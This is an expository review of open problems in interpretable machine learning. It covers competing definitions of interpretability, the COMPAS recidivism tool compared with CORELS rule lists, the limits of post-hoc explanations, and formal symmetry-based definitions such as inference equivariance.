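# Open Problems in Interpretable Machine Learning: Defining Interpretability, Finding Optimal Sparse Models and Measuring Explanation Quality

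## Interpretable models, explanations and the three problems

Interpretable machine learning studies predictive models whose reasoning a person can follow. A related line of research, often called by the same name, tries to accurately explain what models do when nobody can follow their reasoning. Both matter most when a prediction seriously affects someone's life. For example, courts, hospitals and lenders use predictive models to help decide on bail, treatment and credit, and the people they turn down have an interest in knowing why.

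A predictive model is a fixed procedure that takes facts about a case and returns a prediction. These facts, such as a defendant's age or number of prior offenses, are called features, and the outcome to predict is called the label. A learning algorithm produces the model by searching for a procedure that fits the training data, which are past cases with known labels. In *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring*, Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020) stress that the algorithm should not be confused with the model, because an intricate algorithm can produce a very short model, and only the model's complexity matters to its reader.

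A model can fit its training data well by memorizing chance patterns in it. Researchers therefore hold back some cases, the test set, and count how often the trained model gets those right. In ten-fold cross-validation, they split the data into ten parts, train and test ten times with a different part held back each time, and average the results.

### Four kinds of readable model

A decision tree is a branching set of questions in which every path ends at a prediction, called a leaf. For example, the first question in a tree for predicting recidivism (a return to crime) might be whether the person has more than three prior offenses. If so, the prediction is arrest; otherwise, the next question is about the person's age.

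A rule list is a series of if-then statements in a fixed order. The first statement whose condition holds decides the case.

A scoring system gives points for a few facts and compares the total with a threshold. *Interpretable Machine Learning*, a survey by Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), reproduces one for sleep apnea: 4 points for being 60 or older, 4 for hypertension, 2 for a body mass index of at least 30, another 2 if it is at least 40, and minus 6 for being female. A total above 1 is a positive screen. A 65-year-old woman with hypertension and a body mass index below 30 scores 2, so she goes for testing. Without hypertension, she would score minus 2 and would not be tested.

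A linear model multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. It is sparse when most of the weights are zero, so only a few features count. A scoring system is a sparse linear model with small whole-number weights. Dressel and Farid (2018), in *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, built a linear predictor with only two features that came close to matching COMPAS, a commercial risk tool that American courts use. Dartmouth's *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018) lists the two features as age and number of prior convictions.

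### Three rules against COMPAS

COMPAS stands for Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions. It rates defendants from 1 to 10 for their risk of reoffending. In 2016 the news organization ProPublica published an analysis of its scores in Broward County, Florida, for which Larson, Mattu and colleagues (2016), in *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, compared predictions for more than 10,000 defendants with what happened over the next two years. Other researchers took up the data. Among them were Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, who used it to try out CORELS, an algorithm that finds the rule list with the best balance of accuracy and shortness and proves that no other list in its search space does better. One of its lists reads, in paraphrase:

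1. If the defendant is a man aged 18 to 20, predict arrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the defendant is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offenses, predict arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the defendant has more than three prior offenses, predict arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

Anyone can apply this list without a calculator. For a woman with three prior offenses, it predicts no arrest at age 20, arrest at 21, and no arrest again at 24. Her actual risk is unlikely to change that way. Rudin and colleagues defend the list because people can see what it computes and can therefore criticize it, but they do not recommend using it in court.

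Nobody outside the company that owns COMPAS can do the same with it. Experts designed COMPAS from surveys and criminological theory, without a standard learning algorithm, and the formula is a trade secret. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, says that, judging by its documentation, COMPAS would be interpretable if the company published it. In 2020, according to Rudin and colleagues, the company was moving towards publishing it under a patent. But Severson (2026), in *Validation of the COMPAS at the Bernalillo County Metropolitan Detention Center*, still describes the weights as proprietary, although the company has disclosed which variables enter each scale.

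The number of inputs to COMPAS depends on what one counts. The questionnaire has 137 items, and Rudin contrasts "130+ factors" with the two or three in the rule list. When Dressel and Farid counted the same way, the company, equivant, objected in its *Official Response to Science Advances* that most of the 137 items assess a defendant's needs and that the risk score has only six inputs. The two counts are compatible because some inputs summarize several questionnaire items. In *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018) quote the published formula for the violent-recidivism score. It is a weighted sum of two age variables and three subscales, each subscale combining several items. In their 2020 rejoinder, they accept that this score depends on at most 26 of the 137 items.

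The number of items matters because each one can be mistyped. Rudin points out that if clerks mistype 1% of entries, more than half of 130-item questionnaires will contain a mistake (the calculation gives about 73%). The same calculation gives 23% for 26 items and 3% for three. The company's correction therefore weakens the argument considerably, but some of its force remains.

The evidence suggests that CORELS lists and COMPAS are about equally accurate. Angelino and colleagues ran ten-fold cross-validation on 6,907 Broward County records, counting a COMPAS score of 5 or more as a prediction of recidivism, which in these data means a new criminal charge within two years. The CORELS lists were right 66.5% of the time on average and COMPAS 66.0%. The standard deviation across folds was nearly two percentage points, so the half-point difference is too small to be meaningful. Eight other learning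 algorithms, including random forests (large collections of decision trees that vote), did about as well. None of these methods did very well, since 46% of the people in the data had a new charge and predicting no new charge for everyone would have been right 54% of the time.

These numbers call for some caution. The CORELS figure is an average over ten similar lists, one per fold, not the result for the list printed above. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found an important error in the two-year datasets that ProPublica put together, although both tools were tested on the same records. The comparison also favored CORELS, which learned from Broward County cases and was tested on cases from the same county and years. equivant similarly complained that Dressel and Farid's two-feature model had not been validated on an outside sample. That complaint seems fair, but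 a county that wants a risk tool could also train a rule list on its own records.

Angelino and colleagues report that the CORELS rule lists, like COMPAS, wrongly flagged Black defendants much more often than white ones, even though the lists were readable and none of them used race. They suggest that age and criminal record explain the gap, since Black defendants in the data tended to be younger and had an average of 4.4 past crimes, compared with 2.6 for white defendants. A reader can at least see where such a difference could enter a rule list.

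### Black boxes and explanations after the fact

A black box is a model that is too complicated for people to follow, such as a deep neural network, or one that its owner keeps secret, such as COMPAS. The usual remedy is a post-hoc explanation, an account of the model's behavior that a separate method produces after training, often by fitting a simpler model that imitates the black box.

Suppose a black box predicts that a 19-year-old man with no prior offenses will be arrested. A feature attribution would give each feature a number for its importance to that prediction, such as +0.30 for age, +0.10 for sex and −0.05 for the clean record (the numbers are invented). LIME and SHAP are well-known attribution methods. A rationale would name age and sex as the features that mattered, without giving numbers. The rule list needs neither, because its first rule is the whole reason for its prediction.

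Both forms leave things out. Rudin and colleagues compare saliency maps, which highlight the important pixels of an image, to a real estate agent who says that a price comes from the roof and the backyard but never explains how. An explanation can also be wrong about the model, as in the case of COMPAS. ProPublica fitted a regression to the COMPAS scores and concluded that being Black raised a defendant's score even after accounting for criminal history, age and sex. The regression assumed that the score falls in a straight line with age. Rudin and colleagues plotted the raw general-recidivism scores against age and found that the lowest score at each age fell by about 0.056 a year up to age 33, by 0.032 a year until 50 and by 0.021 a year after that. If the formula's dependence on age is curved, a straight-line regression can attribute some of age's effect to race.

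This does not settle whether COMPAS depends on race. The reconstruction rests on assumptions that Rudin and colleagues admit they cannot verify, since only the designers know the formula. The company's researchers answered that the published equation was an informal description for practitioners. Rudin and colleagues replied, reasonably, that readers could not have known that. Two outside groups studied the same secret formula and reached different conclusions, and the company could have ended the dispute by publishing it.

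### What stands in the way

Courts go on paying for COMPAS even though three rules do as well. Rudin named three obstacles to the wider use of interpretable models, and the one that worries her most is commercial. A company can license a secret formula, but there is no clear way to make money from three simple rules. She sees policy as the only solution, and suggests banning black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well.

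Interpretable models also take effort to build. Constraints on a model's form make the computation harder, and a domain expert has to decide which constraints make sense. Many organizations have no analysts trained for this work. Rudin argues that when the stakes are high, a flawed model costs more than the analysts' time.

The remaining obstacle is a belief that black boxes uncover hidden patterns which simple models miss. Rudin replies that if a pattern is strong enough to improve predictions, an interpretable model might find it too, though this isn't guaranteed. The Broward County results fit her view, but the random forest in that comparison had only a handful of simple features, which leaves little room for hidden patterns. COMPAS is the better test because it draws on questionnaire answers that the rule lists never had, and it still did no better than they did.

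The technical agenda is longer. The survey by Rudin and colleagues sets out ten challenges:

1. finding the best sparse logical models, such as decision trees and rule lists;
2. finding the best scoring systems;
3. keeping generalized additive models simple (these add up one curve per feature);
4. case-based reasoning, where a model justifies a prediction by pointing to similar past cases;
5. training neural networks so that separate parts stand for separate concepts that people have named in advance;
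6. doing the same when nobody has named the concepts;
7. drawing data with many features in two or three dimensions without misleading the viewer;
8. building in physical laws or causal knowledge;
9. describing the Rashomon set, the collection of all models that are nearly as good as the best one;
10. interpretable reinforcement learning, where a model learns a course of action by trial and error.

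The list deliberately omits post-hoc explanation because the survey argues that high-stakes decisions should be made without it wherever possible. But many black boxes are in use and people still explain them, so the quality of those explanations is an open problem too.

### The three problems

The survey writes the general task of interpretable machine learning as one formula. Among all models f of some class, find the one that minimizes

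average loss of f on the training data + C × interpretability penalty of f,

subject to any hard constraints on f's form. The loss measures errors, and C sets how much accuracy one would give up for a more readable model. In CORELS the loss is the share of training cases that the list gets wrong, and the penalty is the number of rules. Angelino and colleagues set C to 0.005 for the accuracy comparison, so an extra rule had to remove at least half a percentage point of training error to earn its place.

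The number of rules is only one possible measure of simplicity, however, and the formula does not specify which measure to use. Researchers have no agreed definition of "interpretable", and Rudin thinks no all-purpose definition can exist. Even after a measure is chosen, finding the best simple model for a dataset is computationally hard. Measures of explanation quality also give conflicting results.

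The lack of a definition of interpretability makes the other two problems worse. A search algorithm can prove that a rule list is optimal only for a stated objective, and if that objective measures interpretability by the number of rules, a reader who cares about something else has no reason to accept it. Researchers also cannot agree on how to measure explanation quality until they agree on what an explanation should achieve, and two measures that disagree may be measuring different things.

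## What people mean by an interpretable model

Most people who write about interpretable models agree that interpretability involves human understanding. They disagree about who has to understand, whether that person must understand the model itself or only its predictions, and whether a separate explanation is enough to make a model interpretable.

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, start from a dictionary definition. They call a system interpretable if its workings can be explained or shown "in understandable terms to a human". This covers both the three-rule recidivism list and a neural network with a good enough post-hoc explanation. They admit that nobody has a formal definition of "explanation" either.

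In *Definitions, methods, and applications in interpretable machine learning*, Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019) define interpretable machine learning as the activity of extracting relevant knowledge from a model, rather than as a property of the model. Knowledge is relevant if it gives a particular audience insight into a problem. A doctor diagnosing one patient wants different information from an engineer who suspects that an image classifier discriminates by race. The knowledge can be about relationships in the data or relationships the model has learned. A preprint of the paper mentioned only relationships in the data, which left out much of what the engineer is looking for.

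Rudin defines an interpretable model as one whose form obeys constraints that make its reasoning easier to understand. These constraints come from the domain. A lender might require that more debt never improves an applicant's score, while a physicist might require that predictions obey a conservation law. Rudin and colleagues say that sparsity should usually be one of the constraints for tables of meaningful features but generally not for photographs, since a classifier that used only a few pixels would be no easier to understand. Because the constraints vary by domain, Rudin thinks that no all-purpose definition can exist. She describes a spectrum from models in which people fully understand how the variables relate to one another to models with one light constraint, such as a prediction that must rise with a certain feature.

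The same model can be interpretable under one definition but not another. Suppose a hospital uses a large neural network, and a post-hoc method correctly shows doctors which lab results most influenced the network's output for each patient. Doshi-Velez and Kim could call this system interpretable if the doctors understand the explanations. Murdoch and colleagues could say that the doctors are doing interpretable machine learning, but Rudin would still call the network a black box.

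### What the understanding is for

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, asked why people want interpretability. Measuring a model's accuracy requires only its predictions and the true labels, so people who also ask for an interpretation must want something that accuracy leaves out. Doshi-Velez and Kim similarly argue that the need arises when the formal statement of a problem is incomplete, for example because nobody can write down everything that would make a hiring decision ethical. Sorting mail by postal code needs no explanations, because the problem is well studied and mistakes matter little.

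Lipton found five motives in the literature: trust, causality, transfer to new conditions, informativeness and fair decisions.

Trust is the vaguest of them. If it means confidence that a model predicts well, high test accuracy is enough and interpretability adds nothing. It could also mean willingness to hand over control, and then it matters which cases the model gets wrong. Relying on a model does no extra harm if it errs only where people also err. Rudin and colleagues object to trust as a goal because a readable model may give its users good reasons for distrust. They think such a model should let people decide whether to trust it.

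Some researchers hope that a model will help them find causes, such as smoking for lung cancer. But learning algorithms only find associations, and an unrecorded factor may cause both of the associated variables. Scientists can draw hypotheses from the model, but they need experiments to test them.

The standard example for transfer is a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia and gave patients with asthma a lower risk. This was correct in the data, because hospitals had treated those patients more aggressively, so it would also have improved the model's score on a test set from the same records. But if a hospital had used the model to decide who needed care, asthma patients would have received less of it and more of them would have died. Murdoch and colleagues report that this was a generalized additive model trained on 14,199 patients, and that researchers caught the problem by inspecting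 the model's components one at a time.

Lipton illustrates informativeness with a doctoral student who asks an advisor where to submit a paper. The advisor could answer with just the name of a conference, but the student couldn't combine that with anything she already knows. A diagnostic model can help a doctor by showing similar past patients, even if this reveals nothing about how the model works.

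The remaining motive, fairness, matters in cases like COMPAS, where accuracy is a poor guide to whether predictions discriminate by race. Lipton adds that people should be able to contest decisions about them. For that, an explanation must contain claims that could turn out to be false, and there must be a way to change the decision if they do.

Meeting one of these aims does not guarantee meeting another. Showing a doctor similar past patients might be informative without exposing any racial discrimination, and the pneumonia model exposed a dangerous pattern without establishing its cause.

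### Transparency and post-hoc interpretability

Lipton then divides the properties that are supposed to make a model interpretable into transparency, which concerns how the model works, and post-hoc interpretability, which concerns what else people can learn from it after training. Lipton distinguishes transparency of the whole model, of its parts and of the learning algorithm.

**Simulatability.** A model is simulatable if a person can take the input and the model's parameters and work through every calculation in reasonable time. Murdoch and colleagues add that this person must be someone the interpretation is intended for. One of their examples is a list of seven if-then statements that estimates the risk of stroke for patients with an irregular heartbeat. The first statement puts the risk at 58.9% for patients over 60 who are paralyzed on one side. Lipton concedes that "reasonable time"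 is subjective but argues that human limits narrow it to within several orders of magnitude. That is still a wide range, since three orders of magnitude separate one minute from almost 17 hours.

A model is **decomposable** if every input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. This allows a tree node that tests whether diastolic blood pressure is above 150, but rules out features that nobody can put into words. Even a weight with a plain meaning can mislead. Lipton notes that vaccination may appear to raise or lower the risk of flu depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity. Presumably this is because vulnerable people are more likely to get vaccinated.

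Linear models have **algorithmic transparency** because one can prove that training will arrive at a unique solution, even on new data. Lipton says that deep learning offers no such guarantee. The guarantee matters much more to an organization that retrains its model every month than to a defendant, who is affected only by the finished model.

Post-hoc interpretability includes verbal explanations, visualizations, saliency maps and similar past cases. Lipton notes that when people call human decision-makers interpretable, they can only mean this kind, because nobody can inspect the calculations in a person's brain. But people's explanations can be misleading, as when admissions officers cited "leadership" or "originality" for decisions that journalists and social scientists traced to racial or gender discrimination. Machine explanations can fail in the same way. Lipton describes a model trained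 to explain a game-playing program's moves by imitating what human players had said about their own. The model's explanations could sound plausible without describing how the program chose its moves.

### Interpretable or explainable?

Rudin uses "interpretable" for models that people can read and "explainable" for black boxes with a separate explanation attached. She and her colleagues say there is a "chasm" between the two and object that other researchers lump them together. Murdoch and colleagues deliberately group them, listing "explainable", "intelligible" and "transparent" machine learning as other names for what they call interpretable machine learning.

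Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026), in *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, distinguish the two words differently. They use "interpretability" for understanding a model's structure and "explainability" for connecting that structure to scientific knowledge. They say that, in general, no model is explainable without being interpretable, because one has to understand something about a model before connecting it to physics. In Rudin's terms, models that are explainable but not interpretable are the normal case, since every black box with a post-hoc explanation is one.

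The US standards agency, NIST, has also been inconsistent about whether interpretability and explainability are different. In a report on the psychology of the two terms, NIST (2021) calls them distinct requirements and describes interpretation as relating a model's output to the system's purpose and the user's goals. But NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) lists "explainable and interpretable" as a single characteristic of trustworthy systems.

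People who work with these methods are also divided. Dhaini, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing*, interviewed 15 people with at least two years' experience in language processing, ten from industry and five from universities. Seven said the two words are interchangeable. Ten said explainability is about a model's output, whatever happens inside, and ten said interpretability is about its inner workings. At least two people must therefore have called the words interchangeable and still given "explainability" its own meaning. One interviewee's idea of interpretability included understanding how the model's weights are updated, which is close to Lipton's algorithmic transparency.

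Dhaini and colleagues found that people in industry used the terms more consistently than the academics did. I would give that difference little weight because the groups were so small, especially as only 14 of the 94 experts they first contacted agreed to take part. The interviews do show that experienced people can use the same word for different things, and most interviewees wanted common definitions.

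### Four hard cases

Most of these notions approve of the three-rule recidivism list, so it can't help to tell them apart. Four less comfortable models can:

- A linear model with 1,000 nonzero coefficients, each attached to a feature with a plain meaning. One prediction takes 1,000 multiplications, or nearly an hour and a half at five seconds each.
- A decision tree with 500 leaves. It contains 499 yes-or-no questions, but if the tree is balanced, any one person has to answer only about nine of them.
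- A list of three rules over engineered features that mean nothing to anyone, such as "if component 17 is above 0.4, predict arrest".
- A neural network with four familiar inputs, three hidden units (intermediate calculations) and one output. It has 19 parameters, and a patient person with a calculator could work out a prediction in a few minutes.

None of the authors above worked through these cases, so the verdicts in the table are inferences from their definitions.

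| Notion | Linear model, 1,000 coefficients | Tree, 500 leaves | Three rules, meaningless features | Small neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulatability, whole model | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Simulatability, one prediction | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Decomposability | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Algorithmic transparency | Yes | Depends on the algorithm | Depends on the algorithm | No |
| Post-hoc interpretability | Yes | Yes | Yes, through similar cases | Yes |
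| Understandable or relevant to an audience (Doshi-Velez and Kim; Murdoch and colleagues) | Depends on the audience | Depends on the audience | Probably not | Depends on the explanation |
| Constraints from the domain (Rudin), for tabular data | Usually not | Usually not | Probably not | Only with suitable constraints |

Each of the four cases passes one test, whole-model simulatability or decomposability, and fails the other. The cases were chosen to be awkward, and a short list of meaningful rules passes both tests. Even so, these results mean that transparency can't be measured on a single scale. A person can carry out the three meaningless rules perfectly and learn nothing about why anyone should be arrested. In the large linear model, each coefficient makes sense, but nobody can keep a thousand of them in mind.

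The tree shows why Lipton divides simulatability into two kinds. A patient can understand one diagnosis by following nine questions, but a regulator who wants to know how the tree diagnoses every patient has to read all 499.

The audience matters just as much for the linear model. A doctor at a bedside can do very little with it, but an engineer can check in seconds whether it uses race directly by looking up one coefficient. Other features may still stand in for race.

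Unlike the other criteria, algorithmic transparency doesn't depend on the finished model. The same three rules could come from CORELS, which proves that they are optimal, or from a greedy method that offers no such proof. Post-hoc interpretability has a different weakness as a test. Every model passes because some method can always produce an explanation, so the label is uninformative until someone says what the explanation is meant to achieve.

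### Are linear models more interpretable than deep networks?

People often say that linear models are more interpretable than deep networks, but Lipton argues that this depends on which notion of interpretability they have in mind. Linear models are clearly better on algorithmic transparency. However, they lose simulatability when they have too many features, and decomposability when the features are heavily engineered. In practice, a linear model often needs engineered features to compete with a deep network, which can work on raw or lightly processed data. In Lipton's own work on medical records, linear models could approach the accuracy of neural networks only by giving up decomposability. Deep networks also have an advantage in some kinds of post-hoc interpretation, because they learn internal representations that researchers can visualize or search for similar cases.

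I think Lipton's argument refutes the blanket claim by showing that linear models aren't always interpretable, but it doesn't show that a typical deep network is as easy to understand as a typical linear model. Decomposability requires meaningful inputs, parameters and calculations, and a deep network usually has only meaningful inputs. The small network in the table is easy to simulate because it has 19 parameters, but a network with millions would not be.

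Rudin defends models whose constraints suit the problem, not linear models as a class, so she is not recommending a linear model with 1,000 coefficients for a courtroom. For images, she and her colleagues recommend neural networks designed to work in a way people can follow, for example by comparing parts of a new image with parts of familiar ones. In practice, they build many models that satisfy the known constraints and ask domain experts to choose. The experts' reasons for their choice then help refine the definition of interpretability for that problem.

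They see no reason to treat interpretability differently from predictive performance. Researchers measure performance with accuracy, precision, recall and many other metrics, choose among them according to the problem, and feel no need for a complete list.

I think a single project can do without a universal definition of interpretability. The engineers didn't need one when Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid. Different algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance on a fixed dataset, but being able to interpret the results and reprocess the data brought significant improvements, partly because it exposed errors in the dataset.

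The comparison with performance measures is weaker than it looks, though. Precision and recall have exact definitions, and anyone with the labels can check them. A count of rules is exact too, but testing whether it tracks understanding requires evidence from people. The procedure also doesn't specify whose understanding counts. A criminologist may be happy with a model that a defendant can't follow, and Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest that experts may prefer a larger model that confirms what they know to a smaller one. And if each project refines its own definition, it becomes hard to compare the interpretability of methods that worked for different hospitals.

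### Claims that nobody can refute

Because the term is vague, a paper can call its method interpretable without risk of being proved wrong. Doshi-Velez and Kim describe two common habits. Some researchers show that a system is useful in an application and conclude that it must be interpretable somehow. Others declare a class of models interpretable, such as rule lists or sparse linear models, then look for the best model in that class. Both habits rely on what they call "you'll know it when you see it". They don't dismiss this standard entirely, since people are the right judges, but it gives no way to compare a model that uses few features with one that uses few past cases.

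People still commonly call whole classes of models interpretable. *Transparent AI* (2025), a white paper for organizations adopting such models, describes decision trees and linear regression as "inherently transparent and understandable by design". That description sets no limit on size, so the 500-leaf tree would qualify. *Interpretable machine learning methods for predictions in systems biology from omics data*, a review of biological studies, counts a model as "well-interpretable" if the interpretability community has declared that models of its kind often have properties such as sparsity or simulatability. This rule builds the community's assumptions into the review's results.

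Vague words also make it hard to tell whether researchers disagree. *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (2018) calls interpretability a "suitcase word", a term that carries several meanings, and warns that papers which seem to answer each other may be about different concepts. *Interpretable Machine Learning for Discovery* (2023) suggests that imprecise definitions are a likely reason researchers have not agreed on how to validate their methods.

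Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, make the same complaint about work on neural networks. They say that too few studies state a hypothesis that could fail, and their main example is saliency maps. Many saliency methods produced nearly identical maps after other researchers scrambled the networks' parameters, so a map that highlights a cat's ears may not show that the network recognizes cats by their ears. The maps had looked convincing because they tended to trace edges, which people also notice. Researchers had treated this visual appeal as evidence until someone specified a result that would count against the methods.

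The problem persists. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) argues that claims about a network's internal failures must be open to disproof, and says that current methods that intervene on a network's parts often fall short of this. Some researchers hope mathematics will help, but *The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026), which proposes a formal theory, describes the conditions that make a model interpretable as an open question.

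Even without a theory of interpretability, anyone who calls a model interpretable can follow Lipton's advice to say in which sense they mean it and then show that the model has that property. "Our scoring system is interpretable" is so vague that it can hardly be wrong, whereas "Nurses can calculate this score by hand in under a minute, with fewer than one error in a hundred" can be tested by timing nurses and counting their errors. Doshi-Velez and Kim likewise ask that the evidence match the claim, whether it comes from experts at work, simpler experiments with lay people or a formal proxy such as the number of leaves in a decision tree. A researcher who has only counted leaves can claim that a tree is smaller, but would need to test it on people before claiming that they understand it better.

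## Attempts at a formal definition

The formula that Rudin and colleagues give for interpretable machine learning leaves each field to supply its own constraints. *The Standard Interpretable Model* puts the problem in its barest form:

minimize the error of f, subject to f being "interpretable" for h.

Here f is the model and h is whoever has to understand it, such as an expert, a group of people or another AI system. The quotation marks around "interpretable" are in the original. A computer can minimize error, but it can't enforce the interpretability condition until someone defines it mathematically.

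One option is to define interpretability for a single field. *An Interpretable Deep Learning Model for General Insurance Pricing* (Laub, Pho and Wong, 2025) lists six requirements for models that set insurance premiums. Such a model should show exactly how each factor affects the price and which factors interact, rank the factors by importance, and leave out unimportant ones. The list also includes practical properties, such as prices that change smoothly. A neural network can meet these requirements even if nobody understands all its parameters. Insurers could use the list to settle an argument about whether a pricing model is interpretable, but a hospital would need a different list for its own models.

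Other researchers want one definition for every field. In 2016 Kim, Khanna and Koyejo called a method interpretable if a user can correctly and efficiently predict its results. *Reliability and Interpretability in Science and Deep Learning* (2024) raises the question of whether the user may have tools. Without them, most of modern science would be uninterpretable, because it depends on instruments. But a user with a computer can predict any network's output by running a copy of it, so allowing tools would make every network count as interpretable.

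*The Definitions of Interpretability and Learning of Interpretable Models* (2021) treats interpretability as a relation between two systems, A and B. For a given input, B is δ-interpretable by A if A can match each of B's intermediate results to within a distance δ. The relation can hold in one direction only, just as a teacher may be able to follow a pupil's arithmetic but not the reverse. Someone still has to choose δ, and a larger value makes B count as interpretable on more inputs, but by a weaker standard.

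### Inference equivariance

Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations of Interpretable Models*, turned the 2016 proposal into an equation. Let m be the model, h the user's own reasoning, and τ a translation from the model's symbols into the user's terms. The user can get from an input x to an answer in two ways. She can run the model and translate its output, or she can translate the input and work out the answer herself. The model is interpretable to her, under that translation, if both routes always end in the same place:

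τ(m(x)) = h(τ(x)) for every input x.

The researchers call this property inference equivariance. In their example, an unknown model reads two yes-or-no features of a picture and returns 0 or 1:

| Picture | X₁ | X₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red zero | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Zero, not red | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| One, not red | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the user translates X₁ as "is a one", X₂ as "is red" and the output as "is even". For the zero that is not red, the model returns 1, which translates to "even". If she translates the input instead, she learns that the digit is not a one and concludes that it is zero, which is even. Both translations also lead to the same answer for the other two pictures. To be certain about the model, she would have to check a picture of a red digit one as well.

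By this definition, any function is interpretable in principle, given a suitable user and translation. A model can be partly interpretable if the routes agree for only some inputs.

The phrase "every input" makes the definition impractical to check directly. A model with D yes-or-no features has 2^D possible inputs, so there are 2^100, or about 1.3 × 10^30, possible black-and-white pictures of 10 by 10 pixels. Checking them all at a billion per second would take about 40 trillion years. Barbiero and colleagues incorrectly write that this number of pictures exceeds the number of atoms in the observable universe. Common estimates are around 10^80 atoms, and it would take pictures of about 17 by 17 pixels to exceed that, but checking every 10 by 10 picture is still impractical. Checking only the training pictures is feasible but guarantees nothing about new ones.

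Their solution is to have the model reduce each picture to a few concepts and predict from those alone. With ten yes-or-no concepts, the user has 1,024 combinations to check. The method works only if the concepts keep all the information that matters for the task, and if each concept in the model matches what the user understands by it.

Predictions alone can't confirm that the meanings match. Suppose a model labels its concepts in Latin but swaps two of the labels, so it labels a picture of a zero "unum" (one). It has also learned that "unum" goes with "par" (even). If a dictionary translates "unum" as "zero", both routes lead to "even", but anyone who knows Latin would misread the label. Researchers call this a reasoning shortcut.

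In the January 2026 position paper *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries*, Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues therefore conclude that being able to predict a model's output is necessary but not enough. A symmetry is a change that leaves something else the same. For example, flipping a number's sign does not alter its absolute value. They keep inference equivariance and add three more symmetries, which require the model to discard information irrelevant to the task, use concepts as the user does, and have a form that the user can reason about.

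The last requirement depends on the user. The researchers illustrate this with a model that predicts "yes" when exactly one of two inputs is on. They imagine a student who can think only in weighted sums and a researcher who can also subtract a correction when both inputs are on. No weighted sum reproduces the model, because if each input alone pushes the total over the threshold, both together push it further. The researcher can reproduce it with the correction, so the model is interpretable to the researcher but not to the student.

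### The Standard Interpretable Model

In *The Standard Interpretable Model*, which followed in June, Barbiero's group rebuilt the theory on the assumption that a user has a fixed vocabulary of concepts, a way to score how well each one applies to an object, and limited capacity for reasoning. Such a user might give an object 0.9 for "round" and 0.3 for "small", then multiply the two to get 0.27 for "small and round".

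The researchers turn each premise into a symmetry and each symmetry into a constraint, a quantity that equals zero when the model satisfies the symmetry. The constraint can measure how far a model departs from the symmetry, or serve as a penalty during training. Their running example is a model that recognizes apples.

**Concept alignment** requires each concept to have the same meaning in the model as it has for the user. The corresponding symmetry requires that any change that raises the user's score for a concept also raises the model's. If enlarging an apple raises the user's score for size, it must also raise the model's. The two scores need not rise by the same amount, since people can measure size in different units.

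One computes the constraint by taking pairs of objects in which the user ranks one above the other and adding a penalty for each pair that the model does not rank in the same order. A pair can be any two apples in a dataset, so there is no need to enlarge a real apple. If the user finds two apples equally round, the model may rank them either way.

Matching a user's ranking is different from matching her scores. In a small simulation, the researchers trained one network to copy scores that stood in for a person's. Of the three models, this network had the lowest average error but put the most pairs in the wrong order.

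**Dependence on concepts alone** requires that the output change only when a shared concept changes. The apple's roundness and size stay the same when it is turned upside down or placed against a new background, so the model's apple score must stay the same too.

The constraint compares gradients, which record how fast a quantity changes as each part of the input changes. Let Q_f be a set of perpendicular unit directions that span the gradients of the output, and Q_c a similar set for the concepts. The violation is

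1 − ‖Q_cᵀQ_f‖² / (number of directions in Q_f).

Suppose the input consists of the apple's diameter and the brightness of the background, and size is the only concept. If the output responds only to diameter, the violation is 0. If it responds only to brightness, the violation is 1, and the violation is 0.5 if it responds equally to both.

The hypothesis space must be manageable, meaning that the model must combine concepts in a way the user can handle. A rule with a thousand conditions fails even if each condition is clear. The researchers describe what a user can handle by listing changes that must leave the model's function the same. For a user who can reason only about straight lines, the change is to replace the function's value at each point with the average of its values at equal distances on either side.

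Suppose the apple score equals the roundness score c. At c = 3, the score is 3, which matches the average of the scores at 2 and 4, as required. If the score equals c² instead, it is 9 at c = 3, but the average is (4 + 16)/2 = 10. The constraint is on the second derivative, which measures curvature and is 0 for c and 2 for c².

A model that satisfies all three premises for this user is easy to write down:

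apple score = a × roundness + b × size + d,

where a, b and d are numbers that training sets, and roundness and size are scores that rank objects as the user does. Designers can build this form into the model or add the constraints to the training objective as penalties. Penalties give a weaker guarantee. In another simulation, the researchers penalized violations of the dependence premise at a single point, and after about 1,000 rounds of training the model satisfied it there but not everywhere.

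In a table comparing dozens of methods, the researchers mark linear models, decision trees and even optimal sparse decision trees as meeting none of the three symmetries, because nothing in these models ensures that their inputs are concepts the user shares. This criticism is fair for a tree that splits on pixels or on "component 17", but it seems too harsh for the three-rule recidivism list, whose inputs are age, sex and number of prior offenses. A user who accepts those as her own concepts can follow the list, because it is short and depends on nothing else.

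### Tests on existing models and new ones

The researchers first tested three models that other groups had trained to process both images and text: CLIP, Moondream2 and Qwen2. They made copies of a handwritten digit in increasingly strong red and tested whether the models could rank them by redness. The models often got the order wrong, and the answers from Moondream2 and Qwen2 could also depend on which picture was on the left. But the researchers recovered the ranking perfectly from Moondream2's internal image representations by matching each picture to the nearest of a series of reference pictures.

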